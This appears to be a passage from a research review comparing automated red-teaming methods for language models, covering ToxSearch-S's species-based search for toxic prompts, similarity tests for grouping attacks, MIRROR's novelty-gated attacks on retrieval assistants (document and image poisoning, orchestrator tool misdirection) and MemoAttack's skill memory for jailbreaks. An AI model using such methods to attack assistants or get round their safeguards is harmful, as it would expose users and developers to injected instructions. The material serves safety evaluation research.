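Luck probably explains part of the change. The January comparison used the single highest score across all runs, so one exceptional run could produce the entire gap. In June, Shelar and Desell compared the highest scores of individual runs, so one exceptional run matters much less.

They also pooled all 21 ToxSearch-S runs from June, including those with parallel workers, and ranked the species by their most toxic prompt. The top ten species had toxicity scores from about 0.69 to about 0.42. These species came from at most ten runs, so at least 11 of the 21 runs never scored above about 0.42. A typical June run with species therefore did worse than the best January run without them.

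The budgets may have differed as well. In January, both versions ran for 50 generations, but the number of queries per generation can vary. ToxSearch applies ten operations to each parent and two to each pair of parents, so it can write 22 new prompts from two parents and 36 from three. It uses three parents when progress stalls or average fitness falls. If the version with species used three parents more often, it had more chances to find an extreme result. The June limit of 1,000 evaluations removed any such advantage.

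A limit of 1,000 evaluations also disadvantages a search that divides its effort among species. After the 100 starting questions, 900 evaluations remain, or about 45 for each of 20 species, whereas ToxSearch can use most of its budget to refine its best few prompts. Shelar and Desell suggest that 1,000 evaluations cover only the early and middle part of a search, before many species have stagnated and frozen. No species merged in any of the 21 runs. The experiment therefore hardly tested freezing and merging, two main parts of the design, which are meant to redirect effort from exhausted or redundant species. Longer runs might favour ToxSearch-S, but its poor results at 1,000 evaluations do not prove that they would.

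The program may have changed between the studies. In January, Shelar listed better ways to manage the reserve and select parents from species as future work, and the June description includes rules for both. Either change could have affected the results, as could a difference in how far the model was compressed.

Shelar and Desell think RainbowPlus's wider spread at a small budget comes partly from making larger changes to prompts. RainbowPlus can rewrite a whole prompt for a different risk category in one step. ToxSearch-S mostly makes small changes, such as replacing one word, so a prompt needs many generations to move far from its ancestors. The size of the changes does not explain why ToxSearch-S progressed more slowly than plain ToxSearch, which makes the same small changes.

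All these results come from one target model and one judge, which measures toxicity. Neither study reports an attack success rate, so the figures measure how extreme the replies became but not how often attacks worked.

### More workers, more species

Because writing prompts and querying a model take most of the search time, Shelar and Desell tested a parallel version of ToxSearch-S, in which one central process maintains the species while several workers write and test prompts. Each version ran seven times with 1,000 evaluations per run. The separation ratio in the table is the distance between species divided by the distance within them.

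| Version | Median time | Median species per run (range) | Mean separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parallel workers | 12.8 hours | 19 (14–34) | 1.91 |
| Two workers | 7.0 hours | 14 (4–30) | 1.77 |
| Four workers | 4.0 hours | 40 (27–52) | 1.96 |

Four workers made the search 3.2 times as fast and roughly doubled the number of species, but peak toxicity did not change reliably. The average species may have become weaker, because its best prompt tended to score lower with four workers than with none, though the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.08). A drop would make sense, since dividing 1,000 evaluations among 40 species instead of 20 gives each about 25 prompts instead of 50.

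Shelar and Desell attribute the extra species to timing. They say that more workers tend to split the population into more species because the workers finish at different times and the central process collects their prompts in batches before sorting them. This explanation does not fully fit the results, because two workers produced slightly fewer species than no workers did.

The extra species were about as well separated as those in the other runs, so the program had not simply split the same groups into smaller, neighboring ones. Even so, a tester who judged the search by its number of species would have concluded that four workers made it twice as good. In a later study with 2,000 evaluations per run, Shelar et al. also found that the number of species alone does not show whether a search found attacks that are both strong and varied.

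The most toxic species also rarely shared a subject across runs. Shelar and Desell take this as a sign that highly toxic replies come from rare groups of prompts, not from one weakness that every search eventually finds. If so, a single run would miss many of those groups, however carefully it preserved variety, and a tester might do better to use the time saved by parallel workers for several separate runs.

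## How the similarity measure changes what counts as the same attack

A search that breeds from groups of similar prompts, called species, needs a test for whether two prompts are similar and a method for forming groups from the results. In a November 2026 study, Shelar et al. compared all four combinations of two similarity tests (embedding distance and entailment) and two grouping methods (nearest leader and chaining). Depending on the combination, the search kept dozens of species or effectively just one. The effect on attack scores was too uncertain to rank the combinations.

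Unlike ToxSearch-S, both tests ignore the target's replies, because Shelar et al. wanted to study the text of the prompts alone.

### Embedding distance and entailment

The embedding test uses the same halved cosine distance as ToxSearch-S, but with a much stricter limit. Two prompts count as similar if they are at most about 0.10 apart.

The other test asks whether each text implies the other. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Nine lawyers laughed" entails "some lawyers laughed", but the reverse does not hold. A small language model trained for this task reads both texts together and divides its probability among entailment, contradiction and neither. Shelar et al. run it in both directions and average the results:

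d_ent(x, y) = 1 − [P(x entails y) + P(y entails x)] ÷ 2

At a distance limit of 0.10, the two entailment probabilities must average at least 0.9 for two prompts to match, so neither can be below 0.8. If x almost certainly entails y (1.0) but y hardly entails x (0.1), the distance is 0.45 and the prompts do not match.

In principle, this test could correct a weakness of embeddings. Questions about how to lock a door and how to unlock it have opposite aims, but their embeddings are probably close because the words and subject are nearly the same.

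Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used two-way entailment to group a language model's answers to a question, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as one answer. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found the test 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. They gave the entailment model each answer together with its question, which turns "Paris" into a claim. But attack prompts are mostly questions and instructions, which are neither true nor false, so it is unclear what it means for one to entail another.

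The two-way entailment test can also separate paraphrased prompts and match unrelated ones. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples in which the test rejects equivalent answers because one orders the information differently or adds a correct detail. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an entailment model gave high scores to fragments such as "Bar is at", apparently because they shared words with the text they were compared with.

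Despite these errors, entailment groups answers nearly as well as embeddings do. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both methods with human groupings and found similar levels of agreement. If entailment works much worse on attack prompts, the likely causes are the change from answers to prompts and the way the search forms its groups.

### Leaders and chains

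The leader method resembles the one in ToxSearch-S, but a new prompt joins a species only if its distance from the leader is less than 0.10, and two prompts are enough to start a species. Any prompt removed from a species goes into an archive and no longer serves as a parent.

Chaining uses DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that Shelar and Desell had earlier used to count groups of finished attacks. Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, developed it for data such as maps, where a cluster might be a line of houses along a river. The houses at either end can be far apart, but each is close to the next. Shelar et al. use an incremental version, which updates the groups as each prompt arrives:

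1. Find every stored prompt within the radius of the new one.
2. If there are enough of them, counting the new prompt itself, mark the new prompt as a core point. Recheck its neighbours, which now have one more prompt nearby.
3. If the new prompt is a core point, merge it with every species that has a core point within the radius, and add any unassigned prompts it can reach.
4. If it is not a core point but lies within the radius of one, add it to that core point's species. Otherwise, leave it unassigned.

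Unlike the leader method, chaining has no limit on the size of a species and no archive of retired prompts.

A small invented example shows how a chain can join unrelated prompts. Suppose the radius is 0.10 and each of these five requests is 0.08 from the next:

- A: a joke about lawyers
- B: a joke about lawyers at a wedding
- C: a funny speech for a lawyer's wedding
- D: a speech for a wedding
- E: a menu for a wedding

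A and E are 0.30 apart, and prompts two places apart in the list are 0.15 apart. If two prompts are enough to make a core point, chaining puts all five in one species, although the lawyer joke and the menu are unrelated. With C as leader, the leader method would group B, C and D and leave A and E unassigned. Removing C alone would make chaining form two separate pairs.

*Chain-Detection Between Clusters* describes such bridges as a well-known problem with DBSCAN and notes that a few points can create one. An evolutionary search may be especially prone to them, because crossover between a lawyer prompt and a wedding prompt could easily produce a child within the radius of both. Chaining never deletes a prompt, so the bridge then lasts for the rest of the run.

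### Sorting 3,139 old prompts

Before running any new searches, Shelar et al. sorted 3,139 different prompts from five preliminary runs of ToxSearch-S. To check the species, they gave each prompt a topic by tracing its ancestry to a starting question and finding the most similar starting question with a separate embedding model. They reviewed 1,492 doubtful cases by hand. An off-topic prompt is one that does not fit the topic of its species. The table gives the results at a limit of 0.10:

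| Similarity test and grouping | Species | Unassigned prompts | Largest species, share of grouped prompts | Off-topic prompts, share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leaders | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embeddings, chaining | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Entailment, leaders | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Entailment, chaining | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

Chaining with entailment put 1,549 of the 1,921 prompts it grouped into a species with the wrong topic, and nearly all of those misplaced prompts were in one huge species. Chaining with embeddings misplaced only 39 of 2,358.

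The 6.6% figure suggests that most direct matches by entailment were reasonable. But the leader method was an easier test than chaining, because it left half the prompts unassigned and formed species of only three or four prompts on average. A few bad matches matter much more with chaining, since one false link can be enough to join two species. The archive contains about 4.9 million pairs, so wrongly matching just one pair in 10,000 would create nearly 500 false links.

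Errors could spread less in Kuhn and colleagues' work because they usually needed fewer than 20 answers per question and compared each new answer with only one member of each existing group. This is closer to the leader method than to chaining. They justified using one member by noting that sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. But a model's scores are not necessarily transitive.

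Shelar et al. tested a related property, the triangle inequality, on random sets of three prompts. If two prompts are both close to a third, the inequality limits how far apart they can be. Embedding distances exceeded this limit in 8 of 120,000 checks, never by more than 0.01. Entailment distances exceeded it in 402, by as much as 0.85. In the worst case, two prompts were each within 0.16 of the same neighbour but at least 0.84 from each other. Failures were rare even for entailment, but any that occur close enough to the radius could create a bridge between dissimilar prompts.

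The topic check may favour embeddings somewhat because it relied partly on another embedding model. But in the later searches, species formed by entailment were also less distinct on a measure based on the words they contained. The check covers only topic, so it would count a species as mixed if all its prompts used the same method on different topics.

### Why matching the number of links did not help

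Shelar et al. tested whether entailment produced a larger chained species because the same limit is looser for entailment than for embeddings. They measured edge density, the share of all pairs that fall within the limit. At 0.10, entailment was stricter, linking 0.26% of pairs compared with 0.49% for embeddings. They then compared entailment at a limit of 0.30, where it linked 0.46% of pairs, with embeddings at 0.10. The largest chained species still held 96% of the grouped prompts under entailment and 14% under embeddings.

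This comparison was unlikely to close the gap, because raising the limit only adds links. The other settings are a harder test. When a core point required two prompts, entailment at a limit of 0.05 linked only 0.19% of pairs, yet its largest species held 83% of the grouped prompts. Embeddings at a limit of 0.15 linked more than five times as many pairs, but their largest species held 54%.

The number of species depends on where the links fall. Suppose there are 100 prompts, ten on each of ten topics, and every prompt is linked to all the others on its topic. That makes 450 links and ten species. If we remove one link from each of nine topics and use those nine links to join each topic to the next, there are still 450 links, so the edge density is the same, but chaining now puts all 100 prompts in a single species.

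Even with embeddings, chaining can merge too many prompts if the limit is set too high. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.20 put 96% of grouped prompts in one species, and at 0.30 every prompt belonged to it. The 1.7% figure therefore depends on a limit that Shelar et al. chose by examining this archive. A tester with different starting questions would probably need to choose the limit again.

### Four versions of the search

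Shelar et al. then ran each combination as a full search, along with plain ToxSearch, which has no species. Every version had ten runs of 2,000 unique evaluations, all starting from the same 50 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts and was also the only target. Fitness was the "illicit" score that OpenAI's moderation model gave the reply, reduced by 15% for refusals. The table gives medians over the ten runs, with fitness averaged over the 50 best prompts in each run:

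| Version | Fitness of top 50 | Species | Largest species, share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, chaining | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% |
| Entailment, chaining | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Embeddings, leaders | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Entailment, leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| No species | 0.60 | – | – |

Both chaining versions had higher medians than the leader versions. Shelar et al. estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, resampling the completed runs with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. The estimated advantage of chaining was 0.050 with embeddings (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with entailment (95% interval −0.004 to 0.315). These estimates are not differences between the medians in the table. Both intervals include zero, so the results do not give a reliable ranking of the versions, but chaining could still have a considerable advantage,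 especially with entailment.

Even a clear advantage for chaining would not have shown that the chains were responsible, because the leader versions had retired about a fifth of their prompts by the end (17% with embeddings and 21% with entailment), while chaining kept every prompt in a species or the unassigned pool. The two chaining versions also differed from each other in both the similarity test and the number of prompts a core point needed, which was two with embeddings and five with entailment.

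The comparison with plain ToxSearch is also hard to interpret. Entailment with chaining scored 0.20 higher, but it put nearly all its grouped prompts in one species, and four of the ten runs had only one species. Breeding from separate groups can therefore explain little of the lead. The lead may come from the rules for choosing parents, since the versions with species could also breed from unassigned prompts, whereas plain ToxSearch chose parents from its elite. It may also be due to chance, since Shelar et al. report no interval for this comparison.

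All the scores depend on one small model and one moderation score, which could change if OpenAI updates its moderation model without renaming it. As in the earlier studies, each prompt's fitness depends on a single reply, so the 50 best prompts probably include some that scored well by chance. Shelar et al. list repeated replies, several targets and independent safety judgements as future work.

### No repeated texts, but less variety

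Before each round of testing, the program discards any new prompt whose exact text it has already evaluated, so all 2,000 evaluations in a run went to different texts. The semantic diversity of the 50 best prompts still fell during the search in every configuration.

Some decline was almost unavoidable. The search began with 50 prompts from four public collections, so the top 50 initially included all of them, however badly they scored. As the search found better prompts, it could replace weak starting prompts with several descendants of a strong one.

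A set of attacks can become less diverse without containing any exact duplicates. Suppose 50 unrelated prompts have a mean pairwise distance of 0.45. Replacing half of them with 25 rewordings of one attack, each 0.05 from the other rewordings, lowers the mean to 0.35.

Sudholt described this weakness in the ban on identical strings. Shelar et al. ran no version without the ban, so the experiment does not show that it was useless. It would at least have saved any queries otherwise used on repeats. But it did not keep the best attacks varied, and neither way of grouping clearly slowed the decline in diversity. At the end, diversity was 0.049 higher with chaining than with leaders when using embeddings and 0.023 lower when using entailment, and both intervals included zero.

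In the entailment-with-chaining runs, the strongest unassigned prompts were repetitive. The 70 that scored between 0.9 and 1.0 covered seven topics, and 34 of them came from one starting question about a method of attacking databases. When Shelar et al. inspected one run, they found paraphrases of that question and of another about phishing.

Grouping prompts by entailment therefore produced both kinds of error. It joined prompts on different topics into one giant species and left paraphrases of the same request outside any species, where each counted as a separate attack. A search that treated every unassigned prompt as novel would have rewarded those paraphrases.

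Embeddings with chaining produced a much broader range of topics. In the same range of scores, its runs produced 21 species with 20 different topic labels, and no label applied to more than two species. Part of the contrast with the 34 of 70 comes from counting each species once, however many paraphrases it contains, but counting each unassigned prompt separately. Still, the similarity test is supposed to group paraphrases into one species.

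The 20 topics also appear to come from all ten runs combined. A typical run using embeddings with chaining ended with 55 species, only three of which contained a prompt that scored 0.8 or higher.

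## MIRROR: rejecting every copied prompt before it is tried

The searches that Shelar et al. ran never tested the same text twice. MIRROR, a red-teaming system from Fujitsu, also rejects copies of thousands of attacks that were known before the run began. Singh, Murillo and colleagues (2026) argue in *MIRROR* that this is necessary because several well-known programs succeed largely by copying. In one of their tests, 73% to 84% of the prompts from programs that start with a pool of known attacks were exact copies of benchmark prompts. A high success rate may therefore reflect the quality of the pool rather than the program's ability to find new weaknesses.

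### Four ways to attack an assistant

MIRROR attacks assistants that look up documents and use them to write answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A language model inside the assistant, the orchestrator, decides when to search and which tools to call. Singh and colleagues test four attack surfaces, or places where an attacker can interfere:

- Text poisoning: a document that the assistant retrieves contains malicious instructions.
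- Image poisoning: an image contains the instructions.
- Direct query: the attacker types the attack into the chat.
- Orchestrator attack: the attacker gets the orchestrator to choose the wrong tool or give a tool the wrong input.

In the text-poisoning tests, the poisoned passage is fixed. MIRROR and the competing methods search only for a user query to pair with it, so the novelty figures below apply only to the queries.

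### Learning from past attacks without copying them

MIRROR has a memory of earlier attacks, which it fills from ART-SafeBench, a collection that Singh and colleagues released. The first version of the collection holds 36,192 attacks, all of which a judge had scored as successful against a simulated target. Each has tags for the strategies it uses. Given a new goal, MIRROR does the following:

1. Retrieve the five most similar attacks from memory.
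2. Use their tags to decide which kinds of rewriting look promising.
3. Add the five prompts to a list of banned texts.
4. Write new candidate prompts, and reject any that match a banned text.
5. Improve the remaining candidates by testing changes on a simulator, a language model that stands in for the target.
6. Replay the best candidates on the real target, and count only those that succeed there.

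Past attacks therefore influence how MIRROR rewrites a prompt, but it may not send their text.

Step 5 is a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each point in the tree is a draft of the prompt, and each branch is an operation such as rewording it or splitting it over several turns. At each point, the search picks the operation with the highest value of:

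Q + √2 × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average judge score that the operation has led to so far, and P is its weight from memory. N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, and n is the number of times the search has tried the operation there. The second term favours operations that the search has rarely tried, if memory supports them.

For example, suppose the search has visited a draft 16 times, trying rewording seven times with an average score of 0.5 and splitting once with a score of 0.3. If memory gives both a weight of 0.4, rewording has a value of 0.78 and splitting 1.43, so the search tries splitting next. If memory gives splitting a weight of 0.05, its value drops to 0.44 and the search goes back to rewording. MIRROR runs 24 simulations per search on the text surfaces, each up to six operations deep.

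### The novelty gate

Curiosity-driven red teaming only reduces the reward for repeats, whereas MIRROR makes novelty a condition of success. For a goal g, an attack x counts only if it meets three requirements:

success: κ(g, x, T(x)) ≥ τ when replayed on the target

novelty: norm(x) is not in norm(B)

budget: at most Q target queries, S simulations of depth D, and B_ν rejected candidates

T(x) is the target's response, κ is the judge's score, and B is the pool of known attacks for that surface. The threshold τ is 0.7. The judge scores a firm refusal 0, a soft refusal 0.3, partial compliance 0.5, an invented answer 0.6 and a full success 1, so only a full success passes. The budget allows 12 rejected candidates and eight target queries, or five for image attacks.

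The function norm cleans up a text before the comparison, and MIRROR uses two versions of it. The first standardises white space. The second changes letters to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits. "Tell me a joke about lawyers!" and "tell me a JOKE about lawyers" still differ after the first, but the second turns both into "tellmeajokeaboutlawyers". A candidate has to pass both checks, but the second makes the first redundant, because two texts that match after the white-space clean-up always have the same letters and digits.

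The gate compares each candidate with the benchmark pool, the retrieved neighbours and every prompt it has already accepted in the session. The neighbours probably add little at first, because the memory starts with attacks from the same benchmark.

A rejected candidate never reaches the simulator or the target, so it uses none of the eight target queries. It does use calls to the model that writes the prompts, but Singh and colleagues log those calls separately and don't count them toward the budget.

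### Removing copies from the success rate

To separate discovery from copying, Singh and colleagues report a second success rate:

Novel-ASR = successful attacks that match no benchmark prompt ÷ all cases

They compare MIRROR with five other methods on text poisoning. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, refine prompts from a pool of known attacks. TAP resembles PAIR but follows several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones. Unfiltered sampling takes prompts from MIRROR's memory without the gate. Open-loop prompting writes a fresh prompt for each query and has no pool. GCG searches for text to add to the end of a prompt, here in a version that needs no access to the target's internal workings. Each method attempted the same 100 cases with at most eight target queries per case, so the percentages are also numbers of cases:

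| Method | Starts from known attacks? | Success rate | Novel-ASR | Successes that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | 79% | 79% | 0 |
| Open-loop prompting | No | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| MIRROR | Yes, with the gate | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| Unfiltered sampling | Yes | 58% | 9% | 49 |
| PAIR | Yes | 77% | 7% | 70 |
| TAP | Yes | 72% | 6% | 66 |

PAIR's ordinary success rate is 30 points higher than MIRROR's, but its Novel-ASR is 40 points lower. On the ordinary rate alone, PAIR would rank as one of the best methods for discovering attacks, although 70 of its 77 successes already existed in the benchmark.

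MIRROR is not the best method here on either measure. The two methods without a pool copied nothing, so they kept their full success rates and finished 16 and 32 points ahead of MIRROR. With 100 cases each, a rough 95% interval for the 16-point gap is about 2 to 30 points, so MIRROR is probably less effective on this surface than asking a language model for fresh prompts.

Novel-ASR also understates how well PAIR and TAP might do if they had to avoid copies. Nothing in the test discouraged them from sending known prompts, and any case where they did could not count as a novel success. If each case produced one final prompt, between 16 and 27 of PAIR's prompts were new, and seven of those worked. Its new prompts therefore succeeded 26% to 44% of the time, which is much closer to MIRROR's 47% than the table's 7% is. This is a rough estimate, because the new prompts may have come from unusually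 easy or hard cases. A fairer test would apply the same gate to PAIR and let it try again after each rejection, as MIRROR can.

Novel-ASR is useful for judging a search program but is a poor measure of the target's safety, because a copied attack that works is still a real failure that a developer would want to fix.

### Results on the other surfaces

MIRROR did better on the other three surfaces. The table gives ordinary success rates and, for each surface, the strongest competitor:

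| Surface | Cases | MIRROR | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text poisoning | 100 | 47% | 79% (GCG) |
| Image poisoning | 25 | 76% | 52% (text overlay) |
| Direct query | 100 | 31% | 24% (open-loop prompting) |
| Orchestrator | 100 | 97% | 86% (Toolflip) |

MIRROR's lead is most reliable on orchestrator attacks, where it needed about one target query per success and Toolflip needed about two. However, the task is narrow. The orchestrator chooses between two tools, document retrieval and web search, and an attack succeeds if it changes the choice of tool or the tool's input, though the test never runs the tool.

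On images, MIRROR succeeded in 19 of 25 cases and text overlay in 13, a gap that could be due to chance with so few cases. The seven-point lead on direct queries could also be due to chance. Singh and colleagues do not measure the novelty of image attacks, because their duplicate check compares only text.

Open-loop prompting, which has no memory, tree search or gate, was run only on the two surfaces where the attacker writes a query. It did at least as well as MIRROR there, succeeding in 87 of 200 cases compared with MIRROR's 78.

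Singh and colleagues emphasise that MIRROR works on all four surfaces and performs more evenly than the other methods. They measure evenness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a method's success rates divided by their mean. It is 0.47 for MIRROR, 0.64 for open-loop prompting and 1.41 for TAP, whose success rate was 72% on text poisoning and 0% on direct queries. But the coefficient measures evenness rather than success, so a method that succeeded 10% of the time on every surface would score zero, the best possible value.

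Singh and colleagues also tried a second target, an assistant that sorts security alerts and must reply in a strict format. MIRROR's competitors beat it on this test, which had only 37 cases, 9 of text poisoning and 28 of direct queries. Singh and colleagues attribute the result to a poor match between the target and the attacks in memory, and to the simulator's limited accuracy. If they are right, a memory of past successes can misdirect a search when the target changes.

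### No test of the gate alone

None of these comparisons isolates the gate's effect. MIRROR differs from unfiltered sampling in its gate, tree search, simulator and rewriting operations, and from open-loop prompting in all of these and its memory. Running MIRROR on the same cases with and without the gate would measure the gate's effect directly, but Singh and colleagues write that a strict test of this kind, changing one component at a time, "remains future work".

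The gate could have lowered the success rate. Unfiltered sampling succeeded in 58 cases, 49 of them with copies of stored prompts, which MIRROR could not use. MIRROR succeeded in 47, even with a tree search to make up for the loss. The difference of 11 cases could also be due to chance or a weak search.

The gate may also have made little difference. Open-loop prompting and GCG matched no benchmark prompt even though neither had a gate. A language model asked for a new prompt will rarely reproduce a stored one word for word unless it has been shown that prompt. MIRROR may therefore have avoided copying mainly because it writes new text, with the gate removing the occasional exception. In that case, the gate would have barely reduced attack success or increased variety.

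### New to the benchmark, or different from one another?

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases can pass the gate, as they pass any exact-match test. Some of MIRROR's own operations can also produce copies that pass, because they re-encode a prompt or change its characters, altering the sequence of letters and digits but not the meaning. A stored attack rewritten this way would count as novel, even if the target failed for the same reason as before.

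Novelty against a benchmark also doesn't guarantee variety within a run. Suppose one program finds ten successful attacks that all reword a single idea absent from the benchmark, while another succeeds with ten attacks copied from the benchmark, each based on a different idea. The first program would score better on Novel-ASR, but the second would score better on most of the measures of variety described earlier.

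MIRROR separately measures repetition within a run as the share of prompts that exactly match another prompt from the same run. This measure matters most in a stress test where the target refuses any prompt that matches a list of known attacks, as if a developer had already patched them. With 10,000 attacks on the list, PAIR and TAP copied less from the benchmark, but 93% to 97% of their prompts duplicated others from the same run. MIRROR's rate stayed low at every list size, as its ban on repeating accepted prompts should ensure.

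MIRROR's result is the best evidence for keeping some kind of memory within a run, since blocking known attacks did not make PAIR or TAP explore. But variety fell in the runs of Shelar et al. even without repeats, so the result does not show that MIRROR's prompts used different methods.

Singh and colleagues call filters based on embeddings or entailment a natural next step. They did not use one because the number of duplicates would depend on the filter's threshold. With exact matching, two laboratories with the same prompts and the same pool will always count the same number of copies. This is a good reason to use exact matching for reporting, but a weaker reason to use it for guiding a search, where a filter that sometimes makes mistakes could still save many queries.

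### What the Red Queen experiment found

To justify the gate, Singh and colleagues cite an experiment with computer programs that fight each other. They say it shows that adversarial search can cycle and overfit if nothing preserves diversity. The experiment supports preserving diversity, but not for those two reasons.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a virtual computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, a language model evolved a new warrior to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. The search within each round used MAP-Elites, which sorted warriors into cells by how many processes they started and how much memory they covered.

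Kumar and colleagues measured circular behaviour by counting sets of three warriors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found 77% fewer of these sets when each new warrior faced as many as ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one. Both conditions used MAP-Elites, so the reduction came from the longer list of opponents, not from preserving diversity.

The overfitting has a similar explanation. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, these warriors defeated or tied with 96.3% of the programs, but each warrior, trained against one fixed opponent, did so against only 27.9% on average. They used MAP-Elites here too, so a varied archive did not prevent the overfitting. Over successive rounds against changing opponents, the warriors got better against programs they had never faced. The closest parallel in red teaming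 is to attack many defenders at once, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red, rather than to ban repeated prompts.

In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that every warrior competed for one place. The search then found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds, so keeping a varied archive made the search more effective in this setting. However, unlike the grid, MIRROR's gate does not consider behaviour or protect weak candidates from being discarded.

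The experiment also gives a reason to doubt checks that compare text. Across 96 independent runs, the warriors' results against 317 human-written programs became more alike, but embeddings of their code remained as spread out as before. Comparing the code would therefore have missed the convergence in behaviour. The convergence was weak, and it appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs.

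### MemoAttack: remembering in order to repeat

MIRROR uses its memory partly to prevent reuse, whereas MemoAttack, a program for attacking language models, uses memory to make reuse more efficient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed MemoAttack to stop a search from working out the same tactic again for every new request (*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, 2026).

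The memory stores skills instead of whole prompts. A skill is a named method with a template, an explanation of why it should work, and a record of its results. At each step, MemoAttack reuses a skill, adapts one, or invents a new one. It tends to reuse skills while they are working and to invent new ones when progress stalls. A new skill starts on probation and joins the main pool if it proves useful. MemoAttack retires skills that stop working, occasionally tries them again, and eventually removes those that keep failing.

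MemoAttack chooses skills by Thompson sampling, which balances proven options against uncertain ones. It draws a random number for each skill from a distribution based on that skill's record, and ranks skills with higher draws higher. For example, a skill that has succeeded in one of two trials will get a higher draw than one that has succeeded in eight of ten about 18% of the time, if both records start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. MemoAttack combines two such draws, one for partial progress and one for final success, then adjusts the ranking to suit the current state of the attack. The adjustment takes account of immediate repetition, which gives some protection against overusing one skill.

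Zhang and colleagues tested MemoAttack on three models with 150 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and allowed up to 80 attempts per request. MemoAttack succeeded for 93% to 97% of the requests, compared with 81% to 87% for the strongest competitor on each model. TAP succeeded for 53% to 57%, compared with 0% on direct queries in the MIRROR tests. The two sets of tests used different targets and requests, but the limit of eight queries in the MIRROR tests may partly explain TAP's poor result there.

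Unlike Singh and colleagues, they removed the main components one at a time, using the model Qwen3.5:

| Version | Requests that succeeded | Average attempts per successful request |
|---|---|---|
| Full MemoAttack | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| No adapting or inventing | 86.0% | 19.5 |
| No probation, retirement or removal | 82.0% | 21.2 |
| Skills chosen at random | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| No memory | 72.0% | 25.4 |

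Removing the memory lowered the success rate the most. Selecting from the memory at random did not reduce the number of attempts per success, so the benefit depended on choosing well from past experience. The program also did better when it could create new skills than when it could only reuse old ones, which suggests that some novelty helps even a search built around reuse.

In a longer run of 400 requests, the average number of attempts per request fell from 19.7 over the first 50 to 10.9 over the last 50. Building the initial memory took another 1,145 attempts, which raises the average across all 400 requests from about 14 to 17. Reuse should help most when later requests resemble earlier ones, so the drop might be smaller with a more varied list.

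These results do not measure how varied the attacks were. MemoAttack could probably get a high Novel-ASR while using the same few skills throughout, because applying a skill to a new request produces new text. It looks for near-duplicates among its skills rather than its prompts. If an adapted skill is almost the same as an existing one, MemoAttack merges the two and records their later results together. Fifty versions of one method therefore count as one well-tested skill, which MemoAttack can keep using for as long as it works.
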